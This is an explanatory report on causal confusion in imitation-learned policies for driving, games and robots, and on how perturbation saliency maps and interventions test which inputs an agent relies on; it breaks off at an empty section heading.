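Behavioural cloning trains a network to predict the expert's recorded actions. Engineers usually measure the network's validation error on held-out demonstrations. But the expert produced those demonstrations too, so every association that the expert's behaviour creates in the training data also holds in the held-out data.

De Haan and colleagues compare the clone that waits for the brake light, model A, with model B, which learns from the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only model B drives well. The sign of this problem is that a clone performs worse when it has more information.

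Such a clone can look very accurate on recorded data. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, and the driver brakes for a pedestrian during 20 of them. The light comes on one frame after the braking starts and goes off one frame after it stops. A clone that brakes whenever the light is on disagrees with the driver in two frames, so its predictions are 99.8 per cent correct. On the road, it never brakes, because the light stays off until the driver brakes and the clone is now the only driver.

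In de Haan and colleagues' causal diagram, the previous state and action together influence everything the driver now sees. Some of what the driver sees, such as the pedestrian, causes the next action. The rest, including the light, are "nuisance variables", which correlate with the next action only because the same history influences both. Once the clone is driving, its own actions produce that history, and the correlation no longer helps. De Haan and colleagues call this causal misidentification, though "causal confusion" has become the usual name. Researchers now also apply the term to reward models that learn from human judgements.

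### The same demonstrations with and without the last action

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea in 2019 on five standard tasks: MountainCar, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task, they trained an expert by reinforcement learning, recorded it, and trained two clones with the same network architecture on the recordings. The "confounded" clone also received the expert's previous action, as an extra number in MountainCar and Hopper and as a digit drawn on the screen in the Atari games. The "original" clone received random noise instead of the number, or the game images without the digit.

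Noise is a good control because both networks then have the same number of inputs, but only one gets the information. The Atari comparison is slightly less controlled because one clone has a digit on its screen and the other has none. Giving the second clone a digit that changed at random would have matched the control in the other two tasks.

All the clones predicted the expert's held-out actions almost perfectly. When they performed the tasks themselves, the original clones approached the expert's reward as the number of demonstrations grew. The confounded clones needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or failed completely. In Pong, the confounded clone had the lower validation error but earned less reward, so an engineer choosing by validation error would have picked the worse player.

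The paper also reproduces driving results that Wang, Devin and colleagues published in 2019. Their clones drove in a nearly photorealistic video game using overhead images, and one version also received the car's recent positions. Perplexity measures how poorly a clone predicts the held-out demonstrations, so lower is better.

| Clone | Perplexity | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
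| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The clone with history predicted the expert's actions better than the clone without it, but drove little more than half as far. A car's recent positions show what the driver has just been doing, and predicting that the driver will keep doing it is usually right.

However, a clone that predicts well but drives poorly is not necessarily causally confused. Any clone makes small errors, which take it into situations the expert never recorded. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) names this problem, covariate shift, as one of the main obstacles to relying on cloned policies. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) notes that one earlier paper rejected the causal diagnosis altogether and blamed covariate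 shift driven by feedback. Validation error can also mislead in the other direction. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026) reports that cloned policies often keep improving as they overfit their demonstrations.

The evidence for causal confusion in the 2019 experiments therefore comes from comparing clones that differed only in whether they could see the previous action. Causal confusion and covariate shift can also both be correct diagnoses. Under covariate shift, the clone reaches situations where the light and the pedestrian no longer appear together, and its reliance on the light determines what it does there.

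Statistics on the recordings alone would not have exposed the nuisance variable. A common test is whether an input still carries information about the action once the previous state and action are known. In the confounded MountainCar task, the two true causes shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with the expert's action, and the nuisance variable shared 0.654. Given the previous state and action, these figures fell to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027. None of the three would count as a cause of the action under this test, and the nuisance variable scores slightly higher than the true causes. The test fails because the previous state and action in MountainCar fully determine the present state, so the true causes add no information once the past is known.

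### Searching over what the clone may see

De Haan and colleagues' remedy starts with a mask G, a list of *n* ones and zeros that determines which of *n* inputs the clone can see. There are 2ⁿ masks, far too many to train a clone for each, so they train one network on all of them. At each training step they draw a mask at random, set the hidden inputs to zero and minimise

loss = average over G of ℓ( f(X ⊙ G, G), A )

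where X is the observation, A is the expert's action, ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and ℓ penalises wrong predictions. The network *f* receives the mask as well, which allows it to tell a hidden reading from a reading of zero. After training, every choice of mask gives a different policy from the same weights.

The researchers then look for the best mask, which requires evidence from outside the recordings. In "policy execution" mode, they pick a mask, run its policy through the whole task once, and record the return. In "expert query" mode, they run policies with random masks, select the states where the policies disagree most, and ask the expert what to do there. A mask scores well if its policy agrees with the expert's answers.

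Trying every mask would still take too long, so the search assumes that each visible input adds a fixed amount to the score:

score(G) ≈ w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + wₙGₙ + b

Linear regression re-estimates the weights after each trial. The search then uses a linear energy model, which draws the next mask with probability proportional to exp(w₁G₁ + … + wₙGₙ) and so favours inputs that have done well so far. At the end, the search keeps the inputs with positive weights. With 30 inputs there are more than a billion masks but only 31 numbers to estimate. However, the model cannot represent two inputs that each help alone but do harm together.

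In MountainCar and Hopper, the search kept the true causes and dropped the previous action. It needed only tens of runs when it used policy execution. GAIL, which trains a clone by comparing its runs with the expert's, needed about 1,500 runs to do as well on Hopper. DAgger, which repeatedly has the expert label the states the clone reaches, needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards.

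Hiding single pixels would be useless in the Atari games, so a separate network first compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers, ideally one for each thing that varies in the scene. The compression alone reduced the reward somewhat. In Pong and UpNDown, the search by policy execution matched the reward of a clone that used the same compression and never saw the digit. In Enduro, the search improved the reward. Expert queries did not work in these games, perhaps because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect stand-in for scoring points. To check what the search had discarded in Pong, the researchers gave those features random values and turned the result back into images. The digit changed, while the ball and paddles stayed where they were.

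The method depends on each input representing a single variable. To measure how much this matters, de Haan and colleagues mixed the three MountainCar inputs with a fixed random rotation, so that hiding any one mixed input hid part of all three originals. The reward after 30 runs of policy execution was −145 with mixed inputs and −137 with unmixed inputs. After 20 expert queries, it was −165 with mixed inputs and −140 with unmixed inputs. In the usual version of MountainCar, the reward falls by one point each time step, so the car took about 8 more steps with mixed inputs in the first comparison and 25 more in the second.

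### What the expert used and what the clone uses

The inputs the expert acted on are easy to confuse with the inputs a particular clone acts on. The expert and the clone have to be tested separately, by changing an input and watching the response. Switching the brake light on by hand would make model A brake, but it would not make a human driver brake.

Training a new clone without the light doesn't directly answer either question, because the new clone is a different policy. If it drives better, seeing the light during training did some harm, most likely because the old clone relied on it. If it drives equally well, the old clone may still have relied completely on the light, and the new one may get the same information from the speed reading. The new clone's success also doesn't show what the expert looked at, since a clone may drive well without an input that the expert used.

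The search by returns has a similar limit. It finds the inputs that let one network perform best. In MountainCar and Hopper, de Haan and colleagues could confirm that these were the expert's inputs only because they had built the nuisance variable themselves.

In some tasks the clone cannot observe the input the expert uses. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) describes a simulated four-legged robot in a windy maze. The clone does not observe which way its body is facing, but it does get a compass reading that the wind disturbs. Clones that use the compass turn into walls when the wind changes direction. Methods that leave out the compass learn to get through the maze using position, joint angles and velocities.

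Comparing separately trained policies is still the right way to find out how an input affects training, and the effect can be large. Guo, Dong and colleagues kept a large base policy for a robot fixed and trained a small correction module on the moments when a human operator took over. The module's target was the operator's action minus the base policy's action, and the robot executed the base action plus the correction. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad on a target, the base policy alone succeeded in 57.5 per cent of runs. The success rate rose to 95 per cent with a module that did not receive the base action as input, but fell to 40 per cent with one that did.

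Let *a* be the base action and *f* any estimate of the operator's action. A module that receives *a* as input can output *f* − *a*, and the robot then executes *a* + (*f* − *a*) = *f*. This cancels the base policy's contribution, so the small module has to learn the operator's whole behaviour from a few examples. Guo, Dong and colleagues call this causal confusion, though they acknowledge that its structure is unusual. The label fits poorly, because the base action really is part of the target and the module does not mistake an effect for a cause.

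### From chosen starting points to robot arms

*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to look for the expert's inputs without using rewards or asking the expert further questions. The method requires control over how each demonstration begins. Halfway through a drive, the brake light, the speed and the driver's next action all depend on what happened earlier, so nearly everything is associated with everything else. In the first frame, nobody has braked yet, so if the experimenter places the car and the pedestrian at random, their positions are unrelated to what the light shows.

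The algorithm therefore keeps an input in the first frame if some variable of the starting state is statistically associated both with that input and with one of the expert's actions over the next few steps. Otherwise it hides the input permanently. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited demonstrations, the algorithm will almost surely never hide an input that the expert used. They assume, among other things, that the expert's way of responding does not change over time and that the expert attends only to information from the underlying state. The algorithm may still keep inputs that the expert did not use. For example, it would keep a pedestrian's shadow even if the driver never looked at it, because the shadow depends on where the pedestrian is.

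They tried the method on two small simulated systems. In the first, a cart balances a pole, and a square in the corner of the image changes colour with the last force applied. The algorithm hid the feature that encoded the square, and the resulting clone performed nearly as well as one for which the researchers had covered the square by hand. In the second, a two-jointed arm reaches for a target while a red dot displays its last movements. The masked clone again did much better than the ordinary one but worse than the hand-covered version, probably because the image compression had not separated the dot cleanly from the rest of the image.

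Clean separation is even harder to get from camera images of a real workspace. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, argue that the mask search can work without it. They simulated a two-armed robot that picks up a red cube with one arm and passes it to the other. During training, six other cubes always lay in the same places. A standard imitation policy, ACT, completed the transfer in 89 per cent of runs with those cubes present and 23 per cent after the researchers removed them. Without those cubes, it still touched the red cube in 87 per cent of runs, so most failures came later, when lifting the cube or handing it over.

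Removing the cubes tests a fixed policy, and it shows that ACT's behaviour depended on objects irrelevant to the task. It does not show whether the robot used the cubes as landmarks or behaved differently simply because the emptier table was unfamiliar. Chen and colleagues then trained a version with random masks over its image features and searched for a good mask by running the policy. They report that this version completed the transfer in 82 per cent of runs without the extra cubes and 96 per cent with them. Random masks chosen without a search gave 48 per cent, so the training accounts for part of the gain and the search for the rest.

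The search probably did not discover what the expert used. The mask covers 512 × 15 × 20 = 153,600 features, and a linear regression needs at least as many runs as weights to determine every weight. The chosen mask works, but many others might work as well. The theoretical argument does not settle the matter either, because it establishes only that the link from the true causes to the action is well defined even if the features influence one another. If a single feature mixes the red cube with its neighbours, no mask can keep the cube and hide its neighbours.

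Another way to weaken the dependence is to vary the scene during training, which requires new demonstrations but no search. When Chen and colleagues trained ordinary ACT on demonstrations with one to six extra cubes, each number equally likely, it completed 91 per cent of transfers on the empty table.

### Cars that plan from their own motion

Modern driving planners usually receive camera images and "ego status" (the car's own speed, acceleration and turning rate), often with a navigation command. Ego status is useful, but like the brake light, it also reflects what the driver was already doing.

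In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) examined planners on nuScenes, a collection of real drives that was then the usual benchmark. A planner takes a recorded moment and proposes a path for the next three seconds. Its error is the average distance between that path and the one the human drove. Li and colleagues altered the inputs of VAD, an already trained planner, and also compared planners trained with different inputs.

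| Planner | Average error (metres) |
|---|---|
| VAD with cameras and ego status | 0.37 |
| The same VAD, cameras blank | 0.46 |
| The same VAD, speed reading halved | 3.19 |
| The same VAD, speed reading zero | 6.16 |
| VAD trained without ego status | 1.25 |
| Small network trained on ego status alone | 0.35 |
| No network, straight ahead at current speed | 0.83 |

The small network's results show that a planner can do well without cameras on this benchmark, in which 73.9 per cent of the data is driving straight ahead. They don't show whether VAD uses its cameras. When VAD received blank images, its object detection failed completely, but its planned paths were nearly as close to the human's as before, so its planning relied little on the cameras.

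The errors also bound how far the plan moved. Two paths that are on average 0.37 and 0.46 metres from the human's path cannot be more than 0.83 metres apart on average. Halving the speed reading must have moved the plan by at least 3.19 − 0.37 = 2.82 metres on average. VAD's plan therefore depended much more on this change in speed than on everything in the images, at least in the situations in nuScenes.

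The rise in error after a false speed reading does not show that the planner was wrong to respond. Even a perfect planner's error would rise, because a car moving at half the speed should plan a shorter path, while the benchmark still compares that path with one a human drove at full speed. The planner also benefited from the cameras, since the share of paths that hit the edge of the road rose from 2.47 to 3.71 per cent when the images were blank.

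Engineers have tried several ways of making planners attend to the road. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes one from Bansal and colleagues, who hid the car's past positions in half of the training examples. De Haan and colleagues found that a version of this idea helped in MountainCar and Hopper, but less than their mask search did. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) changes the planner's architecture so that it processes the scene and the car's motion separately, and reports much less reliance on ego status. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) still lists copying the expert's previous action and relying on ego status among the shortcuts of learned planners. Robots that ignore their language instructions have a similar problem.

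Newer benchmarks also replaced the simple distance score. NAVSIM filters out trivial scenes, runs each planned path through a four-second simulation, and awards points for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and making progress. A small network given only ego status scores just 66.4 on NAVSIM, which seemed to show that a good score requires seeing the road.

Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) weakened that conclusion in *Driving on Memory*. They took DrivoR, a leading camera-based planner, and replaced its camera input with memories stored from earlier drives through the same place. These memories can convey the road layout and whether a junction tends to be busy, but nothing about the current cars and traffic lights. They then trained the planner further on the memories.

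| Benchmark | Cameras | Memories | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM, first version, score | 93.7 | 91.1 | 72.9 |
| RealEngine, closed loop, score | 88.2 | 72.3 | 55.1 |
| RealEngine, with inserted road users, score | 53.8 | 28.1 | 39.2 |
| Bench2Drive, routes completed without a fault, per cent | 30.5 | 9.5 | 2.4 |

The planner's NAVSIM score fell by less than three points when it could not see the traffic. Löwens and colleagues examined cases where it still stopped correctly at a red light or a crossing, and found that the recorded car was usually braking already. The planner could detect this from its ego status, and its memory of the crossing was enough for it to keep braking. It also drove more cautiously, which avoids most collisions over four seconds.

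Bench2Drive removes these advantages. Every scenario starts with the car at a standstill, so the first speed reading is uninformative, and the planner's actions affect what happens next over a much longer route. RealEngine also runs in a closed loop, and its inserted road users reduced the memory-based planner's performance the most, though that part of the benchmark has only 21 tests. Because the memory-based planner was trained further, the NAVSIM result shows how little the benchmark requires a planner to use its cameras, not how much the original DrivoR uses them. Measuring that would take a test like Li and colleagues' blank images.

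Blanking every camera tests the whole scene at once, so it can't show whether a planner is braking for the wrong object. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested an already trained planner, SparseDrive, by deleting one detected road user at a time from the list that reaches its planning stage. This requires access to an intermediate step, so it is not a pure black-box test. Over 81 frames from nuScenes, deleting an object that could physically affect the car changed the path by 0.046 on average, on a relative scale, compared with 0.005 for an object that could not. Deleting the most influential irrelevant object in each frame changed the path by 0.048 on average, but this figure uses the largest of dozens of effects, so it is not directly comparable with the 0.046 for a typical relevant object.

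A cue's strong influence on a policy doesn't show that the cue is spurious, because the car in front should also have a strong influence. Guo, Chen and colleagues built an artificial test in which they knew which objects were decoys. Flagging every object with a strong influence was correct 34 per cent of the time. This rose to 95 per cent when they also considered whether the object could physically matter, judging by its position, movement and type. The decoys were roadside objects such as mailboxes and billboards, which suit a rule based on geometry. The same rule could wrongly flag a parked van that hides a crossing, because the van is also stationary and outside the lane, even though a careful driver would slow down for it.

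## Blurring and masking parts of the image

Li and colleagues fed a driving planner blank images and found that its path depended little on the cameras as a whole. To find out which part of an image a policy depends on, a tester can cover one small patch at a time across the whole image and record how much the policy's output changes. The result is a perturbation saliency map, in which the brightness of each spot shows the size of the change. Making this map requires neither a simulator nor a list of suspected cues, so the method suits policies that receive raw pixels. Other saliency maps use gradients, the rates at which the output would change if a pixel changed very slightly, and require access to the policy's internals.

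### One patch at a time

The best-known method for game-playing agents comes from Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. Their network receives an 80 × 80 grey image and, like the CoinRun agent's, has an actor and a critic. To test the patch around pixel (i, j), they mix the image I with a blurred copy of itself, A:

Φ(I, i, j) = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

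Here ⊙ multiplies two images pixel by pixel, and M is a mask that is strongest at (i, j) and fades with distance, with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. The saliency of the patch is

S(i, j) = ½ ‖u(I) − u(Φ(I, i, j))‖²

where u stands for the logits, the raw scores that the network converts into action probabilities. The double bars tell us to square the change in each logit and add up the squares. Greydanus and colleagues test every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 16 × 16 = 256 extra runs of the network per frame. They make a separate map for the critic in the same way. Later methods, which *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) catalogues, vary what they do to the image (blurring a spot or masking an object) and which output they compare.

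Suppose a Pong agent has logits of 2, 1 and 0 for moving up, staying and moving down. To get probabilities, the network raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, a step known as softmax. The result is 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Three invented patches might have these effects:

| Patch blurred | Logits afterwards | Saliency S | Change in action probabilities (total variation) |
|---|---|---|---|
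| Ball | 1, 1.5, 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| Displayed score | 2.1, 1, 0 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| Opponent's paddle | 3, 2, 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

Blurring the opponent's paddle raised all three logits equally, which gave the paddle the highest saliency. The blur had no effect on behaviour, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Greydanus and colleagues computed saliency from logits because the maps came out sharper, but a tester who wants to measure reliance should compare the probabilities.

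Each bright spot comes from an intervention, do(patch = blurred), with the rest of the image held fixed. It shows that blurring those pixels in this frame changes this policy's output. It does not show which property of the pixels mattered, whether the same would hold in the next frame, or whether the change in output would affect the score. The critic's map is less directly related to behaviour. In the terms of Beechey and colleagues, it explains a prediction of the return, since blurring the critic's input changes its estimate but not the game.

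A dark spot is weaker evidence than a bright one. If the policy can use either the ball or the opponent's paddle, like the lamp and the bell under the "either" rule, both are dark. Shapley values deal with this by covering patches in every combination, but 256 patches have 2²⁵⁶ combinations, so *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) estimates the values instead. Blurring also leaves an evenly coloured area unchanged, so empty space far from any edge is always dark, even if the policy relies on its being empty.

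Blurring a single frame can also mislead when the agent has a memory. Greydanus and colleagues noticed that as the ball approached, their Pong agent's map was bright on its own paddle and dark on the ball. They inferred that the ball and opponent move so predictably that the agent hardly needs to watch them, and that it had overfitted to this opponent. But they blurred only the current frame, and the agent's internal memory could hold the ball's path from earlier, sharp frames, so it may still have relied heavily on the ball. Blurring the ball for several frames in a row would distinguish the two explanations.

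### A cue planted in the image

Greydanus and colleagues also tested their method by planting a cue for agents to learn. At the top of each frame, they added a few "hint pixels" whose brightness encoded the action a strong expert agent would most probably take. One group of agents learned to imitate the expert from these frames, while a control group learned from the same frames with random hint pixels. After 3 million frames, both groups scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. In all three games, the saliency maps clearly distinguished the groups, because they highlighted the hint pixels for the agents trained with informative hints.

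This is good evidence that the method can find a cue an agent relies on, although feeding the trained agents false hints would have confirmed their reliance more directly. The hint was also an easy target because it was small, always in the same place and separate from everything else. Cues like the speed of an opponent or a gap in a wall are harder to cover with one blurred patch. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) point out that the planted hint is the only case in which Greydanus and colleagues verified a map. In the other cases, nobody knows which cues the agent relies on, so a map can look plausible and be wrong. Maier and colleagues have built an exact software copy of the Atari console through which gradients can flow, so that researchers can test explanation methods on the console, a complex system with a known mechanism. A trained agent's own mechanism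 remains unknown, though.

The hint-pixel agents were also tested on people. Thirty-one students watched videos of one hint-trained and one control agent playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. When asked which agent had the more robust strategy, 11 students (35.5 per cent) correctly chose the control agent without the maps, and 18 (58.1 per cent) did with them. Without the maps, 67.7 per cent thought that the hint-trained agent mainly used the ball, but with them the same percentage thought it mainly used the hint pixels. Everyone saw the videos without maps first, so some of the improvement may come from watching a second time.

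### The effect on one chosen action

A blur can change the scores of every action at once, as the blur over the opponent's paddle does in the invented example. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, designed a method called SARFA to filter out such effects. It starts from the agent's Q-values, which estimate the return from each possible action. In one of their chess positions, the chess program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. Removing White's queen changes the value of White's moves in general, so earlier methods highlight that queen, although it plays no part in the trap.

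SARFA first applies softmax to the Q-values and measures how much the chosen action's share falls when a feature is removed. Call this fall Δp. It then leaves out the chosen action, applies softmax to the others, and measures how far their shares have shifted relative to one another. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The final score is the harmonic mean of Δp and K, which is low if either of them is low:

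K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

As an illustration, take three moves with Q-values of 3, 1 and 1. The agent plays the first.

| Piece removed | Q-values afterwards | Δp | K | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own queen, not involved | 1, −1, −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Knight that protects the attacker | 1, 1, 1 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Enemy pawn that blocks another good move | 3, 3, 1 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

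The method removes the queen from the map and lowers the pawn's score. Whether the pawn should score lower depends on what the tester wants to know. The pawn doesn't help make the chosen move good, so a commentator explaining the move could leave it out. But removing the pawn from the board makes the agent indifferent between two moves, so the agent relies on it in the sense defined at the start of this report.

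Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 players of moderate to good strength, with or without a saliency map. The players solved 56.67 per cent of the puzzles with no map and 72.41 per cent with a SARFA map. They did worse than with no map when given maps made by Greydanus and colleagues' method (40.84 per cent) or Iyer and colleagues' method (24.60 per cent). The paper's text describes the Iyer maps as marginally better than no map, which contradicts its figures. These results show that SARFA maps help people find the right move, but not that the maps match what Stockfish computed, because any map that highlighted the pieces in the standard solution would help equally, whichever program it came from.

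Puri and colleagues acknowledge that their method tests each feature separately and, because it only removes pieces, cannot show the importance of an empty square. They add that removing a feature can produce an invalid state, so they never remove a king.

### What to put in place of the patch

To hide part of an image from a network, a tester has to replace it with something else. Greydanus and colleagues rejected the simplest replacement, a grey square, because it adds a colour and edges of its own. A grey square might make an image classifier more confident that an image shows an elephant. But an agent trained on crisp Atari graphics has never seen a blurred patch, so a blurred frame can also be off-distribution. The network will still return an action for it, but training never shaped that response, so a large change in output may mean only that the patch was unfamiliar.

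*Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) describes models' unreliable confidence on altered inputs as a fundamental challenge for perturbation-based explanations, and proposes recalibrating it. Beechey and colleagues similarly note that a special value for "unknown" means nothing to an agent that never trained with it. De Haan and colleagues' mask search avoided the problem because its network had trained with hidden inputs.

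The main options differ in what a Pong agent would see in place of the ball:

| Replacement | What the agent sees | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | A faint smear | Unfamiliar texture; average brightness survives |
| Background fill | An empty court | Looks natural only if the fill matches the scene |
| Shuffling (the same patch from another frame) | Usually an empty court, sometimes another ball | Each patch is familiar, but the whole scene may be impossible |
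| Edit to the game's state | A ball somewhere else, drawn by the game | Requires a simulator; may change other relevant things |

Shuffling applies to images the independent draw that Janzing and colleagues recommend, and it produces the impossible scenes that Beechey and colleagues object to. Black squares are a reasonable background fill in most Atari games, where the background is close to black, but in a photograph of a street they leave an obvious gap in the scene.

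Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, measured how much the choice of replacement pixels matters. They compared five saliency-map methods on four games, using agents trained with DQN. In their insertion test, they hid the whole frame with either black or random pixels, then uncovered it 84 pixels at a time, starting with the pixels the saliency map ranked highest. If the map is right, the agent's value for its original action should recover quickly, which gives a large area under the curve. The figures below are averages over 1,000 frames of Pac-Man.

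| Map | Uncovered from black | Uncovered from random pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black squares | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Occlusion with grey squares | about as low as a random map | 2.98 |
| Blur, after Greydanus and colleagues | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 |

The map made with black squares scored best when the test also used black as the replacement, but worse than a random map when the test used something else. Results varied widely between frames, with standard deviations often as large as the averages, but the same dependence on the replacement appeared in other games. Blur had the same problem, although researchers had adopted it partly to avoid this dependence. Huber and colleagues conclude that a map shows only how sensitive the agent is to one type of perturbation. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, lists patch size and replacement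 among the choices that can affect the results of such tests.

Huber and colleagues also ran a sanity check, in which they replaced a trained agent's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and redrew the maps. A map that reflects what the agent learned should change. Maps from Greydanus and colleagues' method changed little when the output layer was randomized, although that layer influences the decision most directly. Using black instead of blur hardly improved the method's results on this check. Measuring only the change in the chosen action's value improved them a lot, which supports Puri and colleagues' criticism of summing the changes over all actions.

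### Forty-six claims and three tests

Researchers have often used saliency maps to support claims that go well beyond which pixels affect the output. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that used a saliency map as evidence. The claims came from 11 papers and all concerned Atari games. Forty offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, for instance that it recognises dawn in a racing game and prepares for the start. Only three had further experimental evidence. In one of those, the researchers suspected that a Pac-Man agent had memorised its route. They placed an extra pellet beside the route, and the agent went past without collecting it.

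Some of the other claims could not have been tested. One was that an agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is hard to say what observation would refute this. Atrey and colleagues recommend writing every claim in a fixed form that includes what is salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about it, and what behaviour should result.

They then distinguish three kinds of change to an image:

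- A distortion changes pixels without changing the state of the game. Blurring is an example.
- A semantics-preserving intervention changes the game's state but keeps the concept under study, as when a researcher mirrors the whole scene and the wall still has a gap in it.
- A fat-hand intervention changes the state in a way that also alters the concept under study or other relevant features. Teleporting the player to a new position is their example.

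Whether an edit is a clean test or a fat-hand test depends on the hypothesis. Moving an enemy closer to the player is a clean test of whether distance matters, but a fat-hand test of whether the enemy's colour matters, because the distance has changed too.

Atrey and colleagues changed the game's state using *Toybox* (2019), a set of Atari-like games that a researcher can pause, export the state from, edit and resume. The game draws the edited scene itself, so every object looks as it did in training. Their agents were trained with A2C, a standard actor-critic algorithm.

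The first hypothesis came from Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Strong agents often break a tunnel through the wall, and the ball then scores rapidly behind it. Saliency maps highlight the tunnel, and many people have concluded that agents aim for it. If so, the high saliency should follow the tunnel when the wall moves sideways, but the tunnel became less salient when the bricks moved left and more salient when they moved right. Mirroring the bricks, alone or together with the ball and paddle, also changed the saliency pattern.

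This result refutes the idea that the agent has a general concept of a tunnel that works anywhere on the screen, but the agent may still aim at tunnels where it usually makes them. Shifting only the bricks also changes the tunnel's position relative to the ball and paddle, which a sensible player would take into account, so the edit is fat-handed as a test of that possibility. In a further version, Atrey and colleagues also moved the ball and paddle, but they measured saliency rather than where the agent sent the ball. Counting how often the ball reaches the tunnel would test aiming directly.

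The second hypothesis was that an agent playing the maze game Amidar used the displayed score as a guide to where it was in a familiar sequence of moves. The score was often as salient as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues changed only the displayed score, in four ways: resetting it to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replacing it with random numbers, fixing it at one value, and starting it at 3,000 and counting down. All four changes affected how the agent's reward accumulated over 1,000 steps, usually because it died early, and Atrey and colleagues single out the resets and random numbers for degrading its play. The saliency of the score stayed close to the original pattern throughout.

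The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was 0.04 to 0.27 for maps that mask objects, −0.10 to −0.02 for blur maps, and 0.26 to 0.29 for gradient maps. The saliency map was therefore nearly useless for predicting which edit would reduce the agent's reward. It did correctly identify the score as something that affects the agent's play, which few people would have guessed, but it could not show how the score mattered.

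In the third case, enemies in Amidar seemed to become more salient as they approached the player, as if the agent were watching for danger. With blur maps, the correlation between distance and saliency in ordinary play was between −0.19 and −0.32 for all five enemies, so nearer enemies were somewhat more salient. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, with no consistent direction. A weak effect of −0.13 remained for the enemy with the most data. Since the link largely disappeared once the researchers set the distance, it was mostly due to something else in the run of play. Neither measurement shows whether the agent avoids nearby enemies, since an agent could do that without any change in its map.

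### Using a map to choose the next experiment

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are good for exploring but poor for explaining. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) put this into practice in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* by adding up the saliency of all the pixels in each object and averaging over 50 frames. This gave them one number per object instead of a picture to interpret. In Breakout, the bricks accounted for about 60 per cent of total saliency in agents trained with the DQN and QR-DQN algorithms and about 20 per cent in agents trained with A2C and PPO, though the agents' scores were often similar.

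The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks. DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward, while A2C and PPO agents lost almost none. Recolouring the score display and the wall above, which changed a similar number of pixels, affected none of the agents. The saliency figures had thus predicted which agents the brick edit would harm. The prediction may not hold for every edit of the bricks. When Blüml and colleagues turned all the bricks red, their DQN agent did slightly better than before, perhaps because the original wall already contains red rows.

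Beylier and colleagues also built a version of Pong with a second ball that earned no reward. The saliency maps of agents trained on it still highlighted that ball somewhat. In 100 trials where an agent could reach only one ball, agents mostly went for the rewarded one but sometimes chased the other. Swapping the balls' colours did not change these preferences. The trials confirmed what the maps had suggested, that the agents still had some interest in the unrewarded ball after training.

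Recent work on robots has added a control for the disruption that any mask causes. *See like a Robot* (2026) studies a policy that receives both the usual images and a map of each pixel's three-dimensional position. Hiding the robot and the target object in this map lowered the success rate on eight pick-and-place tasks. Success was higher when the same mask was moved to an irrelevant place (51.5 per cent) or when equally many scattered pixels were hidden (52.5 per cent), so the extra loss came from what the mask covered. *VLA-Trace* (2026) hides target objects, the gripper, the robot's body and the background in turn, using several kinds of replacement, and takes both the region and the replacement into account when interpreting each loss.

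Newer maps also track changes in behaviour better than those Atrey and colleagues tested, at least over single actions. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) builds its maps from interventions on the image. Changes in a robot's action correlated with changes in its map at 0.78, 0.64 and 0.72 for three types of disturbance. These figures are not directly comparable with the Amidar ones, which concerned reward accumulated over a long run.

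Even a map that passes such tests can highlight a place with no relevant object in it. *GRAF-VLA* (2026) weights its maps by gradients and checks them by masking and uncovering parts of the image across 50 simulated tasks. Its maps were the most faithful of the methods compared in these checks, but they also highlight corners of the image that have nothing to do with the task. The paper attributes this to a known tendency of vision transformers, the type of network that processes the images, to store information about the whole scene in patches that contain little information of their own. Blacking out such a corner could change the robot's action even though nothing shown there matters to the task.

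## Removing or contradicting a robot's instructions

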